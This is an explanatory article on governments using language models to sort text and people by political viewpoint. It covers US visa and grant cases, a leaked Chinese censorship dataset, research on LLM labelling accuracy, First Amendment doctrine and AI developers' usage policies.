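All the victories came from trial courts, and two appeals courts have made it harder for individuals to bring their cases there. In January 2026 the Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, held that Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate arrested over his part in protests about Gaza, could not challenge his deportation in an ordinary federal court. He had to go through the immigration courts and then appeal. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in July for Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia protester. Two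 days later the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result and allowed Khan Suri to contest his detention. Neither the Third nor the Second Circuit decided whether the government may punish speech.

Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so they do not have the independence of federal trial judges. Two of them refused to order the deportation of Mahdawi and of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student whom agents had arrested after she co-wrote an opinion piece about the war. The administration later fired both judges, according to the *New York Times*. In April 2026 the immigration system's appeals board upheld an order to deport Khalil, partly for omissions in his green card application. The board also held that Rubio's letter about foreign policy, unless rebutted, was enough to establish that Khalil was deportable. In September, after Wise's ruling, the board refused to reopen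 his case.

### Flagging political speech in China

Better evidence that someone has used a language model to find political speech comes from China. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, a March 2025 article by Charles Rollet on the news site TechCrunch, describes a dataset that a security researcher known as NetAskari found in an unsecured database on a server hosted by Baidu, a Chinese technology company. The dataset held 133,000 pieces of text, with instructions for a language model to decide whether each one touched on sensitive matters in politics, social life or the military, and to give those that did the "highest priority".

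The texts included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from business owners. The list of things to flag covered political satire and Taiwanese politics. One text alluded to the loss of power with a Chinese saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls. A keyword filter would probably miss that remark, because none of its words is political. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that a language model would let a state control information more efficiently and precisely than keywords and human reviewers can.

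The leaked files include the builders' instructions to the model, so they are strong evidence of what the builders wanted it to do. They are weaker evidence of who the builders were, because they do not name an agency or a company. They describe the purpose as "public opinion work", a term that Chinese officials use for censorship and propaganda. Baidu hosted the server, but that does not implicate it. The newest entries dated from December 2024, so the system was recent, but Rollet could not show that anyone had used it to remove posts from a live platform.

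The files did not name the model either. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring Western social media on behalf of Chinese security services. OpenAI could read what those users had typed, but if the people behind the leaked dataset were running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen their prompts.

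## How well can a language model sort text by viewpoint?

Neither DOGE nor the builders of the Chinese dataset are known to have checked how often their models gave the right label. Political scientists and computer scientists have run these checks on similar tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet supports or opposes a politician. Their results give a rough idea of how many mistakes an official should expect.

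### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers first have people label a sample of texts, following written rules called a codebook. They then give the model the same texts and rules and count how often its labels match the human ones. Because researchers treat the human labels as correct, the test is less reliable when the people who made them disagree with one another.

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

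α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 14 classification tasks from published political science studies, and each labelled the same 100 texts per task. When they looked for commercial issues, they agreed on 90 per cent of the texts on average, but alpha was only 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Few of the texts raised commercial issues, so coders who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed almost as often. When they looked for emotive rhetoric, alpha was about zero.

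A model can make a false positive by flagging a text that does not match, or a false negative by missing one that does. Which mistake hurts someone depends on how the labels are used. A false positive from Fox's screen counted against a scholar, and Fortune (2026) reported that DOGE cancelled a heating and cooling grant as DEI. False negatives are the danger when a funder uses a model to find proposals worth supporting. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared such a screen with a committee's decisions on 959 proposals and reported high false-negative rates, meaning the model missed many proposals the committee had chosen.

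Precision is the share of a model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of matching texts that it finds. Many studies combine them into a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low.

### Scores on political text

The research task closest to viewpoint screening is stance detection, deciding whether an author is for, against or neutral towards a given target. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 3,006 pairs of English texts and targets. GPT-5.6 chose the right label 78.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.8 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

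On 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 scored 74.7 per cent, while two cheaper models scored 55 and 58 per cent. GPT-5.6 made about 655 mistakes, but it confused support with opposition in only 35 of them. In nearly all the others, it either labelled a conversation neutral when the human labellers had marked an opinion, or marked an opinion when they had chosen neutral.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the topic. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hanno Hilbig tested nine models on 34 political tasks, and the best model's accuracy on stance ranged from 65 to 95 per cent.

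| Target of the opinion | Possible labels | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Five political targets | 3 | GPT-5.5 | 77% |
| Donald Trump | 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% |
| The Women's March | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% |
| Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court justice | 2 | GPT-5.5 | 95% |

These scores count any departure from the human labels as a mistake, but people may also disagree on some of those cases. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by giving 13 models the same texts and rules that they had used themselves. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the humans' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed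 with one another most on the texts that had divided the humans.

The three coders had no training for the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, so a practised team would probably agree more often. But an agency that screens in bulk is unlikely to use one. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three coders less often than the models did.

Identifying antisemitic posts is closer to what US officials have tried to do with foreign students. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open-weight models on 11,315 tweets. Human labellers had marked 17 per cent of the tweets as antisemitic, using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which the State Department has adopted. The best model reached an F1 of 0.66. If it wrongly flagged about as many tweets as it missed, about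 a third of its flags were wrong and it missed about a third of the antisemitic tweets.

All eight models flagged a tweet that said Israeli-made weapons "are used for genocide", although the human labellers had not marked it as antisemitic. They also misclassified a baseball fan's tweet because the player's nickname resembled a slur. These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, but they would not settle the dispute over the definition of antisemitism, which critics say treats some political criticism of Israel as hatred of Jews.

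### When few people hold the opinion

A model with a high accuracy score can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 posts for an opinion that 1 per cent of them express. If the model catches 90 per cent of the matching posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it flags 900 posts correctly and 4,950 wrongly.

| | Express the opinion | Do not express it | Total |
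|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model labels about 95 per cent of the posts correctly, but only 900 of its 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 per cent. The general formula is:

precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

p is the share of posts that match, r is recall and f is the share of non-matching posts that the model wrongly flags. If 30 per cent of the posts expressed the opinion, about 89 per cent of the same model's flags would be correct. If only 1 per cent did, f would have to fall below about 0.9 per cent for at least half the flags to be correct.

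The best antisemitism model probably flagged about 7 per cent of the harmless tweets, again assuming that its two kinds of mistake were equally common, so the assumed 5 per cent is not especially harsh. But researchers tend to collect texts that already concern the topic, and a model may wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary posts about food or football.

An agency could still find this screen useful. Its staff would have to read 5,850 posts instead of 100,000, and a shortage of readers limited the ICE analysts in 2025. The people who wrote the 4,950 wrongly flagged posts would then depend on a careful reader to clear them. Fox did not give ChatGPT's answers that kind of review.

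### How labels change with the prompt, the model and the author

Rewording a clear instruction usually changes few labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and found that 95 to 96 per cent of labels stayed the same when the instructions became more detailed. If rewording had changed 5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to Fox, about 58 grants would have received a different label. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most of their models, small changes of wording mattered most on texts the human coders had disagreed about. Fox's undefined question probably produced many such cases.

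A few mistaken labels can change the result of a statistical test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the best models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions (not of the labels) were wrong.

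Baumann and colleagues also showed that, by choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, a researcher could produce a false positive finding for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect. It would be almost impossible to tell the manipulated analysis from an honest one. An official who wants a long list of grants to cancel could similarly try several prompts and keep the answers he likes.

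The choice of model can matter more than the wording. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems that detect hate speech. They built the sentences from templates so they could swap the target group and leave the rest unchanged. For attacks on "woke people", the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.417 from OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.943 from Mistral's. Some systems report confidence and others rate severity, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an agency that flagged everything above 0.5 would get very different lists from the two tools.

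Naming the source of a statement can also change how models classify it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators* (2025), repeated an earlier experiment in which human coders saw the same political statement with different party names. The party name changed whether models called the statement positive, negative or neutral. The human coders had shown bias only towards extreme parties, but the models' bias extended beyond them. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts by Spanish party leaders, cites another experiment in which naming a statement's source broke the agreement between models. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding the author's name, but an officer checking a visa applicant's account already knows whose it is.

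The bias does not always favour the same side. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), researchers told models to adopt a left-wing or right-wing persona. Two larger models became more sensitive to hate speech against their assigned side. A smaller model flagged more hate speech under the left-wing persona, whichever side the speech attacked. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that its classifiers did worst on left-leaning documents and often labelled them neutral. A screen with that flaw would miss more left-wing authors than right-wing ones. Another model could have the opposite flaw, and an agency would not know which flaw its model had without testing it on texts from both sides.

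### Categories with no correct answer

Hilbig advises researchers to label 100 to 300 cases by hand before they rely on a model. Fox had time to do that for his 1,162 grants, but he would first have had to decide what DEI meant. If the staff's "N/A" ratings are the correct labels, all roughly 760 grants that ChatGPT flagged were false positives, but many of those flags were correct if, as Fox believed, any grant about a minority group is DEI. Calculating an error rate requires choosing one of these standards, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer either.

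A written definition would make error measurable. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced one task's vague rules with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement among the humans (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with the humans more. But a clear definition can still be wrong, and *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), from the California Institute of Technology, warns that models will confidently apply a wrong definition if the user supplies it. If an official defined any mention of a minority group as DEI, the labels would be more consistent but the screening would be more discriminatory.

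Without a definition, a model may look for whatever the user seems to want. ProPublica tested this on about 3,500 National Science Foundation grants that Senator Ted Cruz had called "woke" after his aides searched for 699 terms. Its reporters asked a model behind ChatGPT to act as an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI. The model tried to describe how each project might fit those categories, though it found no explanation for some.

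Agencies can also measure a tool's accuracy against their own past decisions. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes how the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, sorted awards in 2025 by the role that DEI played in them. The agency reportedly barred the word "LatinX" because it was not clearly defined. In December 2025 it introduced software that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms. Researchers who are suing the agency say the list came from words common in the grants it had terminated that year. If so, a high score against those decisions would only show that the software repeats the earlier cancellations, including any mistaken ones.

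### Poor accuracy as a reason for a ban

Someone who wants developers to forbid viewpoint screening could point to these error rates, because false flags hurt people who never expressed the targeted opinion. Anthropic made a similar argument in its dispute with the Pentagon, saying that its model was not reliable enough for certain uses.

The argument from errors supports a ban only while models do worse than the alternative, which for most agencies is an official or a keyword list. Recent models already agree with human coders about as often as the coders agree with one another. Accuracy is also getting cheaper. Li and colleagues found that Jev, a small commercial model designed for choosing among fixed options, did about as well as GPT-5.6 on the English texts, for 7 cents instead of $3.90. A developer that banned screening only because models make errors would have to allow it once an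 agency showed that its screen was accurate enough.

Better accuracy also doesn't protect people whose views the government is looking for. In the example of 100,000 posts, a perfect model would spare the 4,950 people who were wrongly flagged, but it would still flag the 900 who were correctly flagged and would also find the 100 who were missed. Judge McMahon reasoned similarly when she held that ChatGPT's errors made no difference. Russia's communications regulator already uses machine learning to find "unwanted" content online, reportedly with high accuracy, according to *CoPE* (2025), and that accuracy makes the regulator a more effective censor.

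Error rates are a better argument for attaching conditions to screening that a developer already allows, such as testing on hand-labelled cases and having a person read the whole text before acting. *SICI* (2026), a paper on stance detection, recommends human review in sensitive settings and warns against inferring personal beliefs from sparse or indirect text. Those precautions would help a researcher studying public opinion, but in a government screen they would mainly make it more certain that the people who lost a grant or a visa held the targeted opinion.

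## What does the First Amendment forbid a government that screens by viewpoint?

The Supreme Court has never held that an official violates the First Amendment merely by sorting texts by the opinions they express. Its cases concern what the government then does to the speaker, such as refusing her money or firing her. A viewpoint screen can therefore run for some time before anyone can challenge it in court, and some screens may be lawful throughout.

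### Choosing what to fund

A government that regulates speech can almost never favour one viewpoint over another. Courts presume that a rule singling out speech on one subject is unconstitutional, and they treat a rule singling out one opinion on that subject as a worse violation. Spending is different because every funding programme has to have a subject, so a cancer institute can reject a grant application for poetry.

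*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the decision most useful to a government that wants to pay for only one side. Congress funded family planning clinics but forbade them to use the money in programmes where abortion was a method of family planning. Health officials then barred the clinics from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one, but required them to refer every pregnant patient for prenatal care. The clinics called this viewpoint discrimination, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that a government that pays for a programme "is entitled to define the limits of that program". The majority pointed out that Congress had set up a National Endowment for Democracy without having to fund the promotion of communism or fascism. Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that the Court had never before upheld the suppression of a viewpoint simply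 because the speakers had accepted public money.

The majority left some limits in place. The clinics could still argue for abortion with other money if they kept that work separate. The Court contrasted this with a law it had struck down earlier, which barred a public broadcaster that got 1 per cent of its income from federal grants from airing editorials, even at its own expense. It also described universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where the government has less power to control speech through conditions on funding. Many of the scholars who lost grants in 2025 worked at universities.

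Four years later, Kennedy's opinion in the University of Virginia case narrowed *Rust* by treating it as a case about the government's own message. The clinics in *Rust* had been delivering a policy on the government's behalf, but the university was paying for students to express their own views, so it could not refuse to fund the religious ones.

*Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001) applied the same reasoning to lawyers. Congress paid for legal aid to poor people but barred the lawyers it funded from challenging welfare laws. The Court struck down the restriction, again by five to four, because a legal aid lawyer speaks for her client and not for the government. It added that where private speech is involved, the government cannot aim even its initial funding decisions at suppressing ideas it dislikes.

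*Velazquez* and *Rust* are in tension, and the Court has never said exactly when each one controls. Suppose an administration created a programme for books that celebrate the nation's founders and used a language model to rank applications by how well they fitted that purpose. *Rust* suggests that it could, at least if Congress had approved the programme. If the administration instead ran an open history programme and used the model to screen out critics of the founders, *Rosenberger* and *Velazquez* suggest that it could not, even though the model might do nearly the same work in both cases.

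The government also may not use its money to control what people say outside the programme it funds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress had required groups that accepted money to fight HIV and AIDS overseas to declare that they opposed prostitution and sex trafficking. The Court ruled against the government six to two. FIRE's *USAID v. Alliance for Open Society International*, a summary from a free-speech group, explains that the condition made organisations affirm a belief they did not hold. The principle would probably bar an agency from judging a biologist's grant application by running her social media posts through a chatbot, since her posts are not part of the project.

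When the same litigation returned to the Court in 2020, the justices held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are affiliated with American ones. Judges have protected noncitizens inside the United States from punishment for their opinions, but a person screened by a consular officer abroad may have no such right. Any challenge to the screening would probably have to come from people in the United States whom it affects.

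### Declining an application and cancelling an award

Competitive grants are a harder problem because officials must judge content to award them. The National Endowment for the Arts rejects most of its applicants, including some very good ones. In 1990, after a dispute over photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe and Andres Serrano, Congress told the endowment to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for the public's diverse beliefs when judging artistic merit. The endowment had turned down Karen Finley and three other performance artists against the advice of an expert panel, and they challenged the new wording.

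In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the endowment to consider decency and respect for diverse beliefs when awarding grants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that the law only added vague considerations to an already subjective process and did not rule out any particular view. She wrote that the government may use wording that might be too vague for a criminal law when it acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". A grant applicant who complains that "DEI" has no clear definition therefore has a weaker vagueness argument than a foreign student who faces deportation under an equally unclear standard.

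O'Connor also wrote that the Court would face "a different case" if the endowment used its subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. The four artists had made such a claim about their own applications, but the endowment settled it before it reached the Supreme Court, paying them the value of the grants they had lost, plus damages and legal fees.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the decency clause obviously discriminated by viewpoint and that this was "perfectly constitutional". In his view, a government that declines to subsidise speech does not abridge it, because the speaker remains as free as before. If a majority adopted that position, the First Amendment would hardly restrict viewpoint screening of grants.

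In the dispute over University of California research grants, the Justice Department's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment stops officials, when they grant or end competitive funding, from considering the viewpoints that academic projects further. The Court declined to hear the case, and no justice noted a dissent, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The lack of noted dissents is weak evidence of what the justices think, because the ruling below was only preliminary and the administration can ask again after a final judgment.

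The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) is the most important appellate decision on the question so far. Its reasoning binds federal trial courts in nine western states. The plaintiffs were researchers who had lost grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, the National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency. The government did not dispute that the agencies had ended the grants because of the researchers' perceived views on DEI or environmental justice. It argued that it was only choosing which programmes to support.

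The three judges answered that the government was treating each grant as a "program". An agency may close a programme or define it narrowly from the start, but these agencies had kept their programmes open and removed particular researchers because of their perceived opinions. The government also argued that *Finley* exempts competitive grants from the rule against viewpoint discrimination. The judges read that case more narrowly, because O'Connor had rejected a challenge to a statute's wording and had expressly left open what would happen if someone proved discrimination in a particular decision.

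The government had not argued that the researchers were delivering the government's message, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether a future administration could defend viewpoint screening with that argument.

The judges' reasoning does not depend on whether an agency cancels a grant or declines to award it. The students in Kennedy's University of Virginia opinion had never received an award. But a cancellation is much easier to challenge. The agency's reviewers have already found the project good enough to fund, so the usual reasons for rejecting it no longer apply and officials have to explain what changed. The recipient also gets a letter and can show what she lost, such as staff she had to dismiss or a research season she missed.

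A rejected applicant has none of these advantages. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a case about a teacher whose school declined to rehire him, the Supreme Court allowed a public employer to defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision without the protected speech. An agency that rejects four applications out of five could often make that argument convincingly. If a language model had lowered an applicant's rank because of her views, she would need the ranking, the prompt and probably her competitors' scores to rebut the agency's argument.

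Her lack of a contract may be an advantage. The government's best argument for moving grant cases out of the ordinary federal courts is that they are contract disputes, and that argument is harder to make against someone who never received an award.

### Why watching is hard to challenge

A person can bring a federal lawsuit only if she has standing, meaning that the government has caused her a real injury, or is about to, and a court could remedy it. A scholar with a termination letter easily meets that test, but someone who only suspects that an agency has run her posts through a language model usually does not.

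*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) is the main obstacle. During the unrest of the late 1960s, the US Army collected information on civilian political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings, and stored it in a data bank. Activists sued, arguing that the programme discouraged people from protesting. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that courts could not hear their claim. Earlier plaintiffs had won by arguing that government action chilled their speech, but in those cases the government had ordered them to do something, forbidden something or threatened a penalty. The Court held that the activists had shown only a subjective "chill", because they knew about the surveillance and feared what the Army might later do with the results.

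The Court made the test stricter in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to likely targets, and some had paid to travel overseas to talk in person. The Court, again dividing five to four, said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted any of their conversations or was about to, and they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a danger they had not proved. When they objected that nobody would then be able to challenge the law, the majority replied that this would not be a reason to find standing.

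In other cases, the Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and the Ninth Circuit applied that standard to the University of California researchers. But the researchers had already lost their grants, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to consider people whom officials had only watched.

A plaintiff who wants to challenge the screening itself therefore needs evidence that officials screened her and that they use the results against people like her. The unions suing over Catch and Revoke can point to public threats by senior officials and to people who have lost visas, while the activists in *Laird* had nothing comparable. That may be enough to distinguish the cases, but Judge Hellerstein has only allowed the unions' claims to go forward, and the government can raise the issue again once the evidence is in.

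A government label can be a legal injury if it becomes public. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), California politician Barry Keene wanted to show three Canadian films that the Justice Department had classified as "political propaganda" under a law on foreign agents. The Supreme Court accepted that the label could damage his reputation, so he had standing. He lost because a majority considered the legal term neutral and noted that nobody had stopped him from showing the films. If an agency published a list of "DEI grants", the people on it might have standing under *Keene*. Their claim would be much weaker if the agency kept the list private.

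### Why the amendment does not bind developers

The First Amendment restricts governments. The Supreme Court applied this state-action rule strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), where two producers said that the non-profit running New York's public-access television channels had suspended them for criticising it. Although the city had chosen the non-profit, the Court held, by five to four, that the non-profit was a private body not bound by the First Amendment. Nor does a company usually become a state actor by working for the government. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Court held that a private school that got nearly all its income from public funds was not acting as the state when it dismissed teachers.

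A developer could therefore ban all viewpoint screening, or even allow it only against opinions its executives dislike. A grantee who lost funding because of a chatbot's answer would normally have a First Amendment claim against the agency but not against the developer. That could change if officials forced the developer to do the screening or worked so closely with it that a court treated the decision as joint. An official's typing a question into a commercial chatbot falls far short of either.

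Developers have their own First Amendment rights, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the leading recent case on how far such rights protect a technology company's rules. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority still said that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion.

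The analogy to a developer works best for rules about what a model will write. A law requiring Claude to produce propaganda on request would closely resemble the Texas law, since it would dictate the content of a product the company made and offered to the public. A developer's ban on viewpoint screening is further from *Moody*, because it limits what customers do with the product, and the output may be only the word "Yes" in a spreadsheet that the public never sees. A court might treat the ban as an ordinary business term, which a legislature has much more freedom to regulate. The developer could reply that refusing to help sort people by opinion is itself a position on a public question, and no Supreme Court decision settles the issue.

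In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform makes an expressive choice at all when it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leaves a language model to decide what counts as hateful. The same question could come up about refusals that a developer did not specifically intend. A written policy approved by the company's executives is easier to defend as the company's own expression.

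*Moody* also concerned laws that applied to companies whether or not they dealt with the government. An agency that dislikes a developer's terms can usually buy from someone else, like any other customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a separate question, whether the government may punish a developer for its public position. The general principle comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike.

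### What a court can order

Even a plaintiff who proves viewpoint discrimination may have trouble getting the grant back. People can sue the United States only where Congress has consented. The Administrative Procedure Act allows suits to set aside unlawful agency decisions, but not where another law implicitly forbids the remedy. One such law is the Tucker Act, which assigns contract claims to a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims in Washington.

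In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in an emergency order, *Department of Education v. California*, that a trial judge probably had no power to make the government keep paying education grants. Josh Blackman, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal's *Suits seeking continued US funding will likely be routed*, predicted that the order would quickly dispose of many other spending cases. In August the Court split its decision in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, which concerned both the cancellation of medical research grants and the internal guidance behind the cancellations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on each part. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court stays district court order vacating NIH grant terminations* explains that she thought challenges to the cancellations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims and challenges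 to the guidance in an ordinary district court. Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices would have let the district court decide both.

The choice of court matters a great deal to a researcher. According to an article from the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Court of Federal Claims can award damages, but it cannot order the government to continue a grant or keep the money flowing while the case proceeds. It also usually cannot hear a free-speech claim, because the appeals court that supervises it held in *United States v. Connolly* (1983) that the First Amendment does not by itself entitle anyone to payment. A researcher sent there would have to argue that the agency had broken the grant agreement, and the court might never consider the viewpoint discrimination.

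Lower courts have since disagreed about how much the two orders cover. In September 2025 a Massachusetts judge ruled that the court could hear Harvard University's First Amendment claims over $2.2 billion in frozen and cancelled grants, but not its argument that the cancellations were arbitrary, according to the National Law Review. Harvard was still defending the judge's jurisdiction in a July 2026 appeal brief (Harvard, 2026). The Fourth Circuit sided with the government in January 2026 and threw out an order restoring climate grants to cities and non-profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says* (2026).

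Two appeals courts later ruled partly for each side. The First Circuit called the administration's 2025 funding pause arbitrary but held that the trial judge could not order the government to pay the states the money it had withheld, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports a similar outcome in August for environmental and infrastructure grants.

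The Ninth Circuit treated the University of California researchers differently depending on their claims. Those whose cancellation letters gave no real explanation had argued that the cancellations were arbitrary, and the judges held that the trial court probably had no power over that claim. Those who could show that they had lost grants over DEI had a constitutional claim. That claim stayed in the trial court, and the judges left in place the order reinstating their grants. The government had asked for a narrower order, arguing that some researchers might find other funding. The judges refused because the researchers had sworn that other money was not readily available, and delay could ruin their projects.

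This gives an agency a reason to keep its screening secret. Researchers who can prove that officials sorted them by viewpoint may get their grants back, but those with only a form letter may find no court to hear their claims. Even the Court of Federal Claims may not hear them, because university researchers are often not parties to the grant agreement, which is between the agency and the university. Judge Morgan Christen acknowledged this problem in a separate opinion and wrote that Congress had not guaranteed a federal court for every such claim.

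The dividing line is also unsettled. Barrett's reasoning in August 2025, as Crowell & Moring summarise it, applied to claims for grant money whatever their legal basis. The government can cite that to argue that First Amendment claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims too. The Ninth Circuit and the judge in the humanities case did not accept this argument, but the Justice Department did not raise the question in its Supreme Court petition in *Thakur*.

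Suing the official personally is not a realistic alternative, because the Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot seek damages from federal officers for retaliating against their speech unless Congress creates that right.

### Labelling, storing and acting

A screen has three stages, and the law gets much stronger at the last.

| Stage | Example | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
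| Labelling | An official asks a model which side a post takes | Almost none under the First Amendment if he obtained the text lawfully |
| Storing | He keeps the answer in a file under the author's name | The Privacy Act, for citizens and permanent residents |
| Acting | He cancels a grant or revokes a visa because of the answer | The First Amendment |

Kennedy warned about officials who examine publications for their ideas to explain why the university's rule was dangerous, in a case where students had already lost their printing money. His warning is therefore weak support for a limit on labelling alone. *Laird* is the closer precedent for an official who only reads and sorts. A government has a weaker legal position when it forces people to hand over private information. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped a state from demanding a civil rights group's membership list.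 Public posts and grant summaries that the agency already holds don't raise that problem.

The Privacy Act of 1974 separately forbids federal agencies to keep records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record is relevant to authorised law enforcement. The Act counts collecting a record as keeping it, so a file that lists people by name beside their inferred opinions could break the law before anyone acts on it. But the Act does not cover student visa holders, and immigration agencies would probably rely on the law enforcement exception. A spreadsheet organised by project may not count as a record about a person. Someone who sues for damages must prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that she lost money as a result, which is difficult if the agency has not yet used the inferred opinion.

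Once an official acts on a viewpoint label, the law is reasonably clear. The official may not cancel a grant in an open programme because of the recipient's opinion, or use a funding condition to control what the recipient says outside the programme. The law is less settled on programmes that favour one view by design, on people outside the country, and on which court can order a remedy.

The law therefore leaves a gap in protection between the first prompt and the termination letter. In the humanities case, the labels were in Fox's spreadsheet before any scholar lost money, and a scholar who had heard about them then would have faced the standing barrier in *Laird*. A usage policy could apply at that point, because a developer does not need standing to enforce its own terms. The developer can refuse a prompt or suspend an account before the screen has injured anyone, and it can act against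 screens that the Constitution probably allows, such as those aimed at foreigners abroad. It can do so only if its policy forbids this kind of sorting and the contract has not waived that protection.

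## What do developers' usage policies say about it?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all publish rules for people who use their AI services, and none mentions viewpoint screening. Screening breaks a company's rules only if it also counts as something the company bans, such as surveillance or an automated decision that nobody checks. Only Anthropic has a rule about censorship.

Some of the policies predate the screening. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, last revised its Responsible AI Policy a week before President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants. Microsoft issued version 2.0 of its code of conduct for business AI services in April 2025, the month DOGE cancelled the humanities grants. The code may have changed since, because Microsoft's (2026) change log lists new wording in related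 AI terms in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and the current version of Anthropic's policy both took effect in November 2026.

Two of the companies also apply their rules to other developers' models. AWS's policy covers third-party models on its cloud, so an official who uses Claude through Bedrock has to follow both Amazon's policy and Anthropic's. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports in *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that since June 2026 Microsoft has applied its code to every model that customers run through Foundry, its platform for renting AI models. An agency that ran Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok or a Mistral model there would have to follow Microsoft's code as well as the model's own terms. Microsoft wrote those model-specific terms into its contract documents in January 2026, then in June moved them to a web page that it can edit without recording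 the change in its monthly log.

### What triggers a ban

A company that wants to limit screening can restrict the purpose of the work, the kind of customer, what the model may infer about a person, or use without human review.

Rules on surveillance depend on purpose. Anthropic forbids customers to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring, among other things, their "online activities, communications, or associations". The ban also covers analyzing data already collected and building or improving tools for such tracking. A contractor who used Claude to write code for a visa-screening product would therefore violate the ban even if the finished product ran on a different model.

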